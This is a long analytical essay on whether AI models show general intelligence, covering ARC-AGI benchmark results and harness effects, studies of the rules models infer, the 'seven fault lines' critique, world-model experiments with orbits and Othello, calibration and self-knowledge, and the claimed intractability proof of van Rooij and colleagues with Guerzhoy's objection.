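ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required longer chains of reasoning, and its designers tried to make it harder to solve by exhaustive search. People took an average of five minutes per puzzle, though they could solve most of the original puzzles almost immediately. Models without extended reasoning again scored close to zero. *Deep Learning with Python* says that solving this test will need something beyond current methods of test-time adaptation. The best score rose from 3.0% to over 90% in the fourteen months to July 2026, so the test is weak evidence of a lasting gap.

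### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by trial and error what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and that people can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This leaves out people who gave up, so it is a fairly demanding standard for the models.

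On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It sends the model the current state of the game, passes the model's action back to the game and determines what the model can see of its own earlier work.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit. The foundation published these results on games that it had not made public (costs are in thousands of dollars):

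| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |

With the adapter, Astra finished almost everything even at the lowest setting, and for less money. This suggests that it had struggled on the Standard harness mainly because it lost track of what it had already worked out, and less because it couldn't discover the rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an earlier result that supports this. With the same two changes, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the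 first level on the official leaderboard.

The right figure depends on the question. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%. For a comparison with people, the adapter may be fairer, because a person halfway through a game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago and doesn't have to rely on notes. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, and now reports both scores.

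People other than a commercial model's makers can also write a harness for it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model with an official score of 30.16%. The figure comes from the vendor of the software being tested, so it needs independent confirmation.

The website EconoTimes was still reporting Astra's two scores on 28 October 2026. They may soon be out of date, if they aren't already, because by the end of November a ranking of user preferences in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) included newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

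### Whether models find the intended rule

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it, so Beger and colleagues asked three models from 2025 for both an answer and the rule behind it on each of 480 ConceptARC test grids. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had reported a large gap between people and the best models on ConceptARC. By 2025 the gap in accuracy had closed, at least for text. OpenAI's o3 got 77% of the grids right when it received them as rows of digits, one digit for each colour, while people, who saw pictures, got 73%.

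The puzzle about top and bottom shapes was one of those tests. A human participant wrote that the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the code numbers of their colours, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test. o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes, which did not fit the examples.

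An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least common colour codes, sort them and take the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. Both rules give 2 for a row coded 1, 2, 3, but for a row coded 7, 1, 4, the correct answer is 1 and Claude's rule gives 4. The two rules happened to give the same answer on the real test grid, so Claude's rule would have passed if only accuracy were scored.

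The researchers judged that about 27% of the correct grids from o3, and about the same share from Gemini, came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The gap between the models and people could be smaller, because about another 19% of people's correct grids had rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%. People might also have used odd numerical rules if they had seen digits in place of colours. A stated rule may not be the one a model used, although the grid agreed with the rule in over 90% of the cases that the researchers checked.

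When the tasks were shown as pictures, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 got only 29% of the grids right, even when it could write code to analyse the image, but it stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini got 6% right and stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, so they could state the right rule and still produce the wrong answer.

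Unintended rules matter most when they fail on new cases, which a single test grid may not reveal. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles of the same kind, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model they tried, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

This result has more than one possible explanation. A solver that always knew the right rule but slipped on 5% of grids would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. But Qwen averaged 63% over all the grids. If its errors had been unrelated slips, spread evenly over the puzzles, it would have solved all ten grids for only about 1% of puzzles. So it probably had a rule that always worked for some puzzles and a rule that worked only sometimes for others. The study reports no human scores on the new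 puzzles. It also left out the strongest commercial models, so it doesn't show whether Astra has the same weakness.

Mondorf and colleagues also checked whether the models' internal representations were more similar for two puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving a shape, than for two that call for different operations. In Qwen's middle layers, they were more similar in 73% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. Controlling for how similar the grids looked reduced this only to 72%. The models seem to have formed abstractions that apply across many puzzles, though these match the operations better than the concepts the puzzles' designers had in mind. Nobody has yet shown that the models use these representations to reach their answers.

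### Learned in the test or bought beforehand

Chollet objected that o3 had achieved its score by using a lot of computation. He writes in *Deep Learning with Python* that a program could, in principle, solve ARC without intelligence by trying every possible rule until one fitted the examples. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore publishes cost next to accuracy, and its *Leaderboard* calls the relationship between the two a key measure of efficiency.

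This standard differs from the 2019 formula, which measures information but not computation. Chollet mentioned computing time and energy there as factors that others might add. A program that tried every rule would have very low priors and experience, because it would start with almost no knowledge of the solution and use only the few examples in the puzzle. The formula would therefore seem to rate it as highly intelligent whenever it found the right rule. If exhaustive search is not intelligence, the formula needs a term for computation.

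The objection from cost has weakened. Astra scored 99.9% on the whole set of unpublished games at a cost of $18,817, less than it cost to run o3 on a single grid puzzle at its highest setting. People are still cheap by comparison. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or roughly $13 a game, plus $5 for each game they completed. It also estimates that the energy a brain uses in a session would cost 0.6 cents if bought as electricity.

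Training data is a more serious problem for the claim that models adapt efficiently. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network called VARC from scratch on their puzzles. It got 18% of the test grids right when trained on three examples per puzzle and 77% when trained on 24, which was better than any of the large models in the study. The same design improved because it had more examples of the rules it would have to apply, which is what Chollet means by buying skill.

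The large models may have gained some of their skill in a similar way. Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, the public puzzles from the first two ARC tests with each digit replaced by a symbol, such as "?" for 1. The average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Since the digits only stand for colours, the change should make no difference to someone who has understood the rule. The researchers conclude that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to their usual format. The model may also have had more practice with grids of numbers than with grids of punctuation, for instance in ordinary computer code. Either way, some of the score depended on familiarity with the digits. But 65% is still far above GPT-4.5's 10%, so that familiarity can't account for most of the improvement.

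### Has a model crossed the line?

The main evidence that it has comes from ARC-AGI-3. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It could not have done this by trying random moves until something worked. ARC Prize admits that before the launch it had expected action efficiency to remain "a dividing line between humans and AI". It thought that even a model that completed a game would need much more exploration than a person. This clear prediction turned out to be wrong within six months.

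Astra's notes also look like the kind of abstraction that Chollet thought deep learning lacked. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and wrote out plans as ordered sequences of changes. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added modules for combat and for predicting where patrols would move. The whole system could be described as a network combined with program search, as Chollet recommended, although the network wrote the programs itself and no engineer had designed them for that game.

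Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model is a step change in how efficiently it learns to solve new environments. The foundation still declines to call it AGI, saying that the games are narrow in scope, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It had already said when the test launched that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

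Others doubt that any of these tests measured general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that Chollet's approach risks measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet's own account of chess supports this worry. Once a type of puzzle is famous, developers can prepare systems for it, as they did for chess, without making them more generally intelligent. New rules in each puzzle make this preparation harder, but the experiment with symbols suggests they don't prevent it.

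This argument also weakens the case for using ARC as evidence of a deep difference between networks and people. Low scores were supposed to show that models lacked fluid intelligence. If ARC measures only a knack for puzzles, low scores showed only that models lacked that knack, and the years in which larger models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 were weak evidence of anything more general.

The stronger reason for doubt is that action efficiency covers only part of Chollet's denominator. It counts a player's actions in the game but not the knowledge and abilities the player started with. Suppose a person and a model both finish a game with a skill of 0.9 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.2, and both need experience worth 0.1. If the person starts with priors of 0.2 and the model with 0.7, the person's intelligence on this task is 0.18/0.3 = 0.6 and the model's is 0.18/0.8, or about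 0.23. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Astra has trained on an enormous amount of text and code, but the human players also started with what they had gained from evolution, childhood and, in many cases, years of video games.

Chollet's textbook proposes settling the matter by controlling what a system knows and has experienced, then measuring how well it does on tasks its makers could not have anticipated. BabyLM controls language experience by limiting the number of words a model is trained on. The ARC tests control only the experience a model gets during the test, so they can show that Astra adapts to new games in few moves, but not how much training that required.

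## Seven proposed fault lines between human judgement and text prediction

Some critics object to how models reach their answers, however often the answers are right, so a model that finishes unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people would not impress them. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that language models complete patterns in text and do not form beliefs about the world. They divide human judgement into seven stages, match each with a step in a language model, and find a difference in kind, or fault line, at each stage.

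They also worry about the effect on readers, and use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces checking whether something is true. They think this harm persists even when a model's answers are accurate.

### What the seven differences are about

Some of the seven proposed fault lines concern the experience and interests behind a judgement. Others concern the mechanism that produces it, or an ability that a test could detect from outside.

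| Fault line | What models supposedly lack | Example | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perception and social cues | A model treats "say that again and see what happens" as neutral, but a listener hears a threat | Origin |
| Parsing | A grasp of the whole situation | A program cuts text into pieces and mishandles a prefix that means "not" | Mechanism |
| Experience | Memories and an intuitive sense of physics and other minds | A model accepts an impossible event because texts describe such events | Origin |
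| Motivation | Emotions and goals | A model refuses to let a woman be harassed to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but accepts torturing her | Mechanism |
| Causal reasoning | A model of causes and effects | Models do much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relations | Mechanism |
| Metacognition | A sense of their own uncertainty | A model writes "I'm not sure" without any internal signal of doubt | Ability |
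| Value | A stake in the outcome | A bad judgement can cost a person a job but costs a model nothing | Origin |

The grounding example is unfair because a person who had only the transcript would also miss the tone of voice. A proper test would give people and models the same text. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite research in which models have improved at recognising sarcasm but still do it less well than people. This gap is measurable, and further training might close it.

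The parsing example compares the first step of one process with the finished result of another. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, mention a common program that cuts "unhappiness" into the tokens "un", "h" and "appiness". The model's later layers combine each token with its context. The word "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" appeared earlier. Human vision also depends on later processing, since a single light-sensitive cell in the eye cannot recognise a bat.

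The experience example has better support. In one of the altered false-belief stories that Ullman gave to language models in 2023, someone finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, could pass the original version but still miss that this person would know what was inside. Keller and Eisenmann report a 2025 study in which Pi and colleagues found that many such errors occurred because the models had not inferred that people can see through the bag. Telling the models this removed many of the errors. So a lack of visual experience probably mattered, but a sentence of text could often make up for it.

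The example about harassment and torture shows that a model's moral answers can be inconsistent. People are often inconsistent about such cases too, even though they have emotions and goals, so inconsistency can't show that a model lacks them.

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the experimental work behind the seven fault lines. Quattrociocchi, who took part in the research, describes it for general readers in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026). In one experiment, 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources and gave their reasons. The models often reached verdicts similar to the people's, but their reasons reflected patterns of wording, whereas the people appealed to facts, past events and experience.

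This is weak evidence about mechanism because, on Quattrociocchi's own view, the reasons a model gives for a rating are only further plausible text and can't show how it arrived at the rating.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an earlier version of the grounding argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

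The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply with the sort of praise B would have given. But then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between language and something outside it, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

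The octopus argument makes one claim about meaning and another about ability. The claim about ability depends on what the octopus has read. It has seen only two people's messages, while a large language model was trained on survival guides and many descriptions of sticks, and can give sensible advice about the bear. Bender and Koller could answer that the model is recycling what other people wrote. The test should then be a problem that nobody has written about, and researchers can measure how well models generalise to such problems.

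Text also carries more information about the world than the story suggests, since models trained only on text can estimate roughly how similar colours look to people. Many current models also train on images and sound, so an argument about form alone does not cover them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that these models still receive processed data and do not explore anything with a body.

In *Scientific American*, Quattrociocchi compares a language model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. Most patients would be uneasy to learn this about their doctor. They would still need her record to know whether she diagnoses badly, because they have learned only where her knowledge came from.

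### Writing as a walk on a graph

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a language model as taking a random walk on a graph. Each point on the graph is a token, and each arrow from one token to another has a probability of being followed. The model writes a sentence by repeatedly picking an arrow at random according to these probabilities and following it. They say the walk never converges on a conclusion, and that falsehoods are to be expected because true and false continuations are drawn from the same distribution.

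With fixed arrows, this would be a poor description of a transformer. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" both end in "is", but a good model gives "Paris" a high probability after one and "Rome" after the other. No single set of arrows leading from "is" could do both. Quattrociocchi and colleagues allow for this by making the probabilities depend on the whole context, meaning all the text so far, so each context needs its own set of arrows. With 100,000 possible tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens, the number of possible contexts is

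100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000

The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so no computer could store these transitions in a list. The model has to compute them from its weights each time, and nearly every long context it receives is new.

The graph therefore describes only what a computation outputs, not how it works. A program that prints "rain" with a probability of 0.7 might contain a detailed simulation of the atmosphere, or only a count of how often it rained last year. The description also fits people. Given everything said so far in a conversation, there is some probability that a speaker's next word will be "yes", but this doesn't show that the speaker has no beliefs.

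Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that scale "sharpens likelihood, not validity". The two can differ, since a common myth may be more likely in a text than the truth. But the likeliest text is often correct. In a text full of correct sums, the likeliest number after "36 + 59 =" is 95, and a model whose training data didn't include this sum needs some method of adding to find it. Developers also train some systems directly for validity. AlphaProof learned formal mathematics by reinforcement learning and produces proofs that a computer can check. Keller and Eisenmann report that it reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

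The claim about epistemia is not a prediction that larger models will fail at some task. If epistemia persists even when every answer is accurate, no test score could show that a model is free of it.

### A simple objective and a complicated mechanism

In July 2026, Keller and Eisenmann traced many arguments against machine understanding to two misconceptions. One is that a simple training objective implies simple processing. They point out that evolution rewards little more than survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form lasting bonds. Training a network to predict the next token might likewise produce complicated processing, because such processing improves prediction.

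The analogy shows only that this could happen. As evidence that it has, Keller and Eisenmann cite research on the internal activity of language models. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They traced the model's internal activity and found that it first got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. A direct association between the two cities would not have required the step through Texas.

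Another result bears on the claim that nothing inside a model separates truth from falsehood. Bürger and colleagues recorded the activity in Llama-3-8B, a small open model, while it processed true and false statements. They then trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of that activity, to tell the two groups apart. The probe classified 94% of new statements correctly. The statements were all unambiguous, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy on disputed ones. The result shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

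The other misconception is that thought is all or nothing, so one kind of failure proves its absence. Keller and Eisenmann object to concluding from failures on the transparent bag test that models cannot represent other people's beliefs at all. They note that this ability varies among people too. This is a fair reply to anyone who argues from isolated failures, but it is less effective against Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who argue mainly from architecture and say their conclusion would hold even if models never failed. The evidence from inside the models is a better answer to them.

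### Orbits without gravity

A network that predicts well might have a world model, an internal representation of the things and laws that produce its data, or it might only have many useful shortcuts. To find out which, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* The transformer predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen.

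Johannes Kepler could do this in the seventeenth century by fitting ellipses to the orbits. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that falls with the square of the distance, so a planet twice as far from the sun is pulled a quarter as strongly. His theory also applied to new problems. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave their network the new problem of predicting the force on a planet after training on a few examples. A network that already encoded Newton's law should have learned this easily. Theirs predicted the forces poorly, and the formula that best fitted its predictions was nonsensical and changed from one set of solar systems to another.

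They ran a related test on networks trained on moves from Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on a few labelled sequences, and recorded what it predicted for others. They repeated this many times with new random labels. If a network has a model of the game, two sequences that reach the same board should always get the same prediction, and two that reach different boards should often get different ones. The networks tended instead to group sequences by which moves were legal next. Different boards can allow the same moves, so a network can predict the next move without telling those boards apart.

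This matters in practice, because Vafa and colleagues found that models which did better on such tests also learned related new tasks better.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to find gravity to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded position. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, and each bin was treated as a separate token with random starting numbers. Before training, the network therefore represented neighbouring bins as no more related than bins on opposite sides of the solar system. Training only partly corrected this. When Liu and colleagues estimated each bin's position from the trained network's encoding, the best straight-line fit accounted for 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Because gravity depends on distance, the network could not work out the force without accurate distances.

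In small experiments with a single coordinate, they found that the unexplained share of the variation followed a rule:

unexplained share ≈ 0.52 × data^(−1.15) × bins^1.33

Doubling the data cuts the unexplained share by about 55%, but doubling the number of bins multiplies it by about 2.5. In larger experiments with 7,000 bins, extra data helped less and less, and longer encodings hardly helped. Using 128 bins improved the results dramatically. So scaling worked poorly here because of how the researchers had divided space into bins.

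Liu and colleagues then gave the network plain coordinates and added noise to its training data, which made it less sensitive to its own small errors. It now fitted ellipses well, as Kepler had. To get from Kepler to Newton they shortened its memory. Newton's laws need only the last two positions, since for short time steps

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moving straight towards the sun was 10 units away and is now 9. Without gravity, it would next be at 8. If gravity pulls it 0.2 units closer during this step, it will be at 7.8. A network with access to a whole orbit can predict the next point by continuing the curve, but one given only the latest positions needs something like the acceleration. When its memory was restricted in this way, the network developed internal representations of the force.

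The result shows that a general-purpose transformer trained only to predict can learn a Newtonian model. But Liu and colleagues already knew the law, and they gave the transformer a short memory as a hint based on it. A scientist who did not yet know the law would not know which hint to give. Their planets also orbited a fixed sun in ideal ellipses. We can infer little from either study about large language models, whose training data includes physics textbooks.

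### Learning about causes

The orbit networks received only observations and could not intervene in what they observed. This is a real obstacle to causal knowledge, because very different causes can produce the same observations. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but to learn whether pushing the needle down would bring rain, someone has to push it rather than just record the readings.

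Quattrociocchi and colleagues think language models are in this position, with only correlations between words to go on. But people write about what happened when they changed things, so a model's training text includes reports of experiments as well as observations. Some models can also run experiments themselves. GPT-6 Astra did so in the ARC-AGI-3 games, and must have learned which actions cause which effects there.

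The drop in performance on unfamiliar causal relations suggests that the models in those studies relied on associations learned from text. They may still have had some causal model, since people also reason better about familiar and plausible material. Success in small games with fixed rules is limited evidence that language models can reason about causes in medicine or economics. Causal reasoning seems to be a matter of degree, and it is unsettled how well current models do it.

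### Knowing when they are unsure

The claim about metacognition is the easiest of the seven to test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that language models "lack metacognition entirely". They say a model has no internal monitor of its own reliability and must always produce an answer, whereas a person can decline to judge.

A model has to produce some token, but the tokens can spell "I don't know". Researchers need to test whether it produces them at the right times. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) distinguishes between stated confidence that tracks the model's real uncertainty and stated confidence that is a habit of style. To find out which a model shows, researchers can compare its stated confidence with its accuracy over many questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

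Good calibration doesn't show that a model can distinguish its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 70%. The second gives 60 answers a confidence of 90%, of which 54 are right, and 40 answers a confidence of 40%, of which 16 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first could be repeating 70% out of verbal habit and match its score on this test by chance. Only the second shows any sign of distinguishing between its answers. If it declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would answer 60 questions and get 90% of them right.

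*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls this further property "discrimination" and finds that it varies. On some sets of questions, the AI tested was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

Better signals may be available than the one a model gives by default. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to estimate the probability that they know the answer to a question, which they called P(IK), for "I know". *Knowing What You Know* (2026) uses a score of the same name in a system where a model processes business transactions and people correct its mistakes. The accuracy predicted by the score differed from actual accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average. When people corrected one of two transactions but not the other, the uncorrected one had the higher score about 85% of the time.

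Human reviewers checked the 20% of transactions with the lowest scores, and 92.5% of those needed correcting. The other 80% went through automatically and contained 29.1% of all the errors. Per 1,000 transactions, these figures imply about 261 errors, of which 185 went to reviewers and 76 did not. Selecting by the model's ordinary confidence would have missed about 95. This is only one application, and the score missed more than a quarter of the errors, which is far from perfect self-knowledge. But this result would be impossible if nothing about a model's processing indicated when it was likely to be wrong.

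One reply to the seven fault lines, generalising from such cases, is that any finite reasoner, human or artificial, has to decide under uncertainty, acting when its confidence is high enough and holding back otherwise. People calibrate their confidence from the consequences of their actions, while AI systems calibrate theirs from statistical patterns. On this view, the two differ in how well they are calibrated, not in kind.

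This seems broadly right for metacognition, except that in the transaction system the model supplied only the score. People decided that the lowest 20% should go to reviewers, so the system as a whole withheld judgement. The reply is weaker for grounding and value. A perfectly calibrated model would still have learned mostly from data that people recorded, and being wrong would still have no consequences for it.

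## The claimed proof that human-like cognition cannot feasibly be learned from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like or human-level cognition by training a system on data about people. This is the most explicit claim of a limit in the debate. It covers every learning method, present or future, so if it is right, neither larger networks nor more data will be enough.

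Van Rooij and colleagues accept computationalism, the view that cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. On that view, a program that behaves like a person exists in principle, but they argue that engineers have no feasible way to find it.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do and can use any learning method. The data consist of pairs of a situation and a behaviour. A situation might be everything said so far in a conversation, and the behaviour might be the next remark. Dr. Ingenia's task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A that satisfies

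probability that A(s) is in B(s) ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

The terms have the following meanings:

- s is a situation drawn at random from a distribution D, which determines how often each situation occurs and what people do in it. The number n is the maximum length of a situation, written in binary digits.
- A(s) is what the program does in that situation. The program can be no longer than a limit K, which represents the available computer memory.
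- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the set of those that people might show in situation s. Dividing the size of B(s) by the size of B gives the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random.
- ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat that rate.

Training only has to produce such a program with a probability of at least δ(n). Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be small but must be non-negligible, meaning that for large n they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d.

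Suppose situations are n = 100 digits long and there are 1,000 possible behaviours, 50 of which are human-like in any given situation. A random choice would be human-like 5% of the time. If δ and ε are both 1/n, or 1%, Dr. Ingenia needs a program that is human-like 6% of the time, and only one training run in a hundred has to produce it. Such a program would be useless, but van Rooij and colleagues chose such a weak requirement on purpose, because if meeting it is infeasible, so is meeting any stricter one.

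### What intractable means

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². If n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in ten microseconds. The same computer would take about 40 trillion years to finish a method that needs 2^n steps.

Van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning intractable because it is NP-hard. A fast method for solving any NP-hard problem could be used to solve every problem in a large class called NP quickly, including many scheduling and logic problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but no one has proved it, so the theorem depends on this assumption. This is a minor reservation, since much of computer security depends on stronger assumptions of the same kind.

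### The Ingenia Theorem

The proof works by reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already take to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver can draw examples that each consist of a string of n digits and a label, 0 or 1. The solver also gets a length limit k and a guarantee that one of two things is true:

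- Some fast program no longer than k always gives the right label.
- No program of that length is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1 − c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 100 and c = 0.5, the second case means that no short program is right more than about 50.1% of the time. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that distinguishing this case from the first, in which a perfect program exists, is NP-hard, so there may be no quick way to find a perfect program even when one exists.

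The reduction then goes as follows:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method, M, for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour, with K equal to k. There are two labels and one is right, so the chance rate is 1/2.
3. Run M many times and test each resulting program on new examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

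If M succeeds in only one run in a hundred, the chance that all 500 runs fail is less than 1%. So the procedure is almost always right, and it is fast because M is fast. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

### Decoys

They conclude that existing AI systems, which they call "decoys", have not solved the problem, because each came from a fast method or from a slow one that someone stopped early. They say a decoy may seem human in casual tests but will be wrong in exponentially many situations, and that rigorous tests will keep revealing its errors. They expect the same of any system engineers build in the next few decades.

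They also apply the argument to single capacities such as language and reasoning, since these have to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They think engineers could not build a mind piece by piece either, because quickly making all the pieces and quickly putting them together would be a fast method for building the whole.

In practice, they are arguing against what they call makeism, the belief that building cognition is enough to explain it. They still want cognitive scientists to use computers to state theories precisely and check what follows from them.

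The low bar is a problem for van Rooij and colleagues' account of existing systems. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, programs should fail even to beat chance once situations become long enough. Language models show no sign of this. A text of 1,000 tokens, each one of 100,000 possible tokens, is a situation about 17,000 binary digits long, yet a good model's next token is plausible far more often than a random one would be. Van Rooij and colleagues cite tests in which models behave differently from people, but a model can do so and still perform far better than chance.

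Success at 17,000 digits doesn't contradict the theorem, because "non-negligible" describes what happens as n grows without limit. For the same reason, the theorem can't show that a particular system has to fail at any particular length.

### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues use D to mean two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce the problem, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a fast program could generate.

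The proof relies on this wider meaning at the second step, where M receives the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Those examples may look nothing like human behaviour, so a method could fail on them and still learn well from people. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every distribution of this kind. It shows that no fast method can learn human behaviour only if human behaviour is among the hard distributions, which the paper doesn't prove. Computer scientists had known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions cannot be learned from examples.

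Guerzhoy shows the gap by applying the same proof to other tasks. The mathematics uses nothing specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" and conclude that no network can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although a convolutional network learned to do so in 2012. One could also "prove" that no program can learn to tell dark images from bright ones, a task that requires only averaging the pixels and comparing the result with a threshold.

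He also compares the argument to the mistake of calling a particular SAT puzzle hard just because SAT is NP-hard. A SAT puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "Ann or Bob or not Carl", and the task is to determine whether some assignment of true or false to the names satisfies them all. No known method solves every such puzzle quickly, but a fast method exists for puzzles in which each condition mentions at most two names. Judging whether a particular puzzle is hard therefore requires looking at its structure.

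### Sixty yes-or-no features

An example shows how much structure matters. Suppose someone decides whether to accept an invitation based on 60 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining and whether a friend is going. There are 2^60 possible situations, or about 10^18. A computer that listed a billion of them every second would need more than 36 years to list them all.

Now suppose the person gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of those that are present, and accepts if the total reaches a threshold. Rain might count for −2, a friend's presence for 3 and free food for 2. If the threshold is 2 and nothing else applies, she will go out in the rain for a friend and free food (a total of 3), but not for the friend alone (a total of 1).

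A learner has to find only 61 numbers, the 60 weights and the threshold. As a rough guide from learning theory, a rule that fits all the examples will be wrong on new ones at a rate of about

number of adjustable numbers / number of examples

With 6,100 examples, that is 61/6,100, or 1%. The learner has seen about one in every 190 trillion situations. It can still do well on the rest because each feature is present in half of all situations, so what it learns about the weight of rain applies to more than 10^17 of them. There are also fast methods for finding suitable weights.

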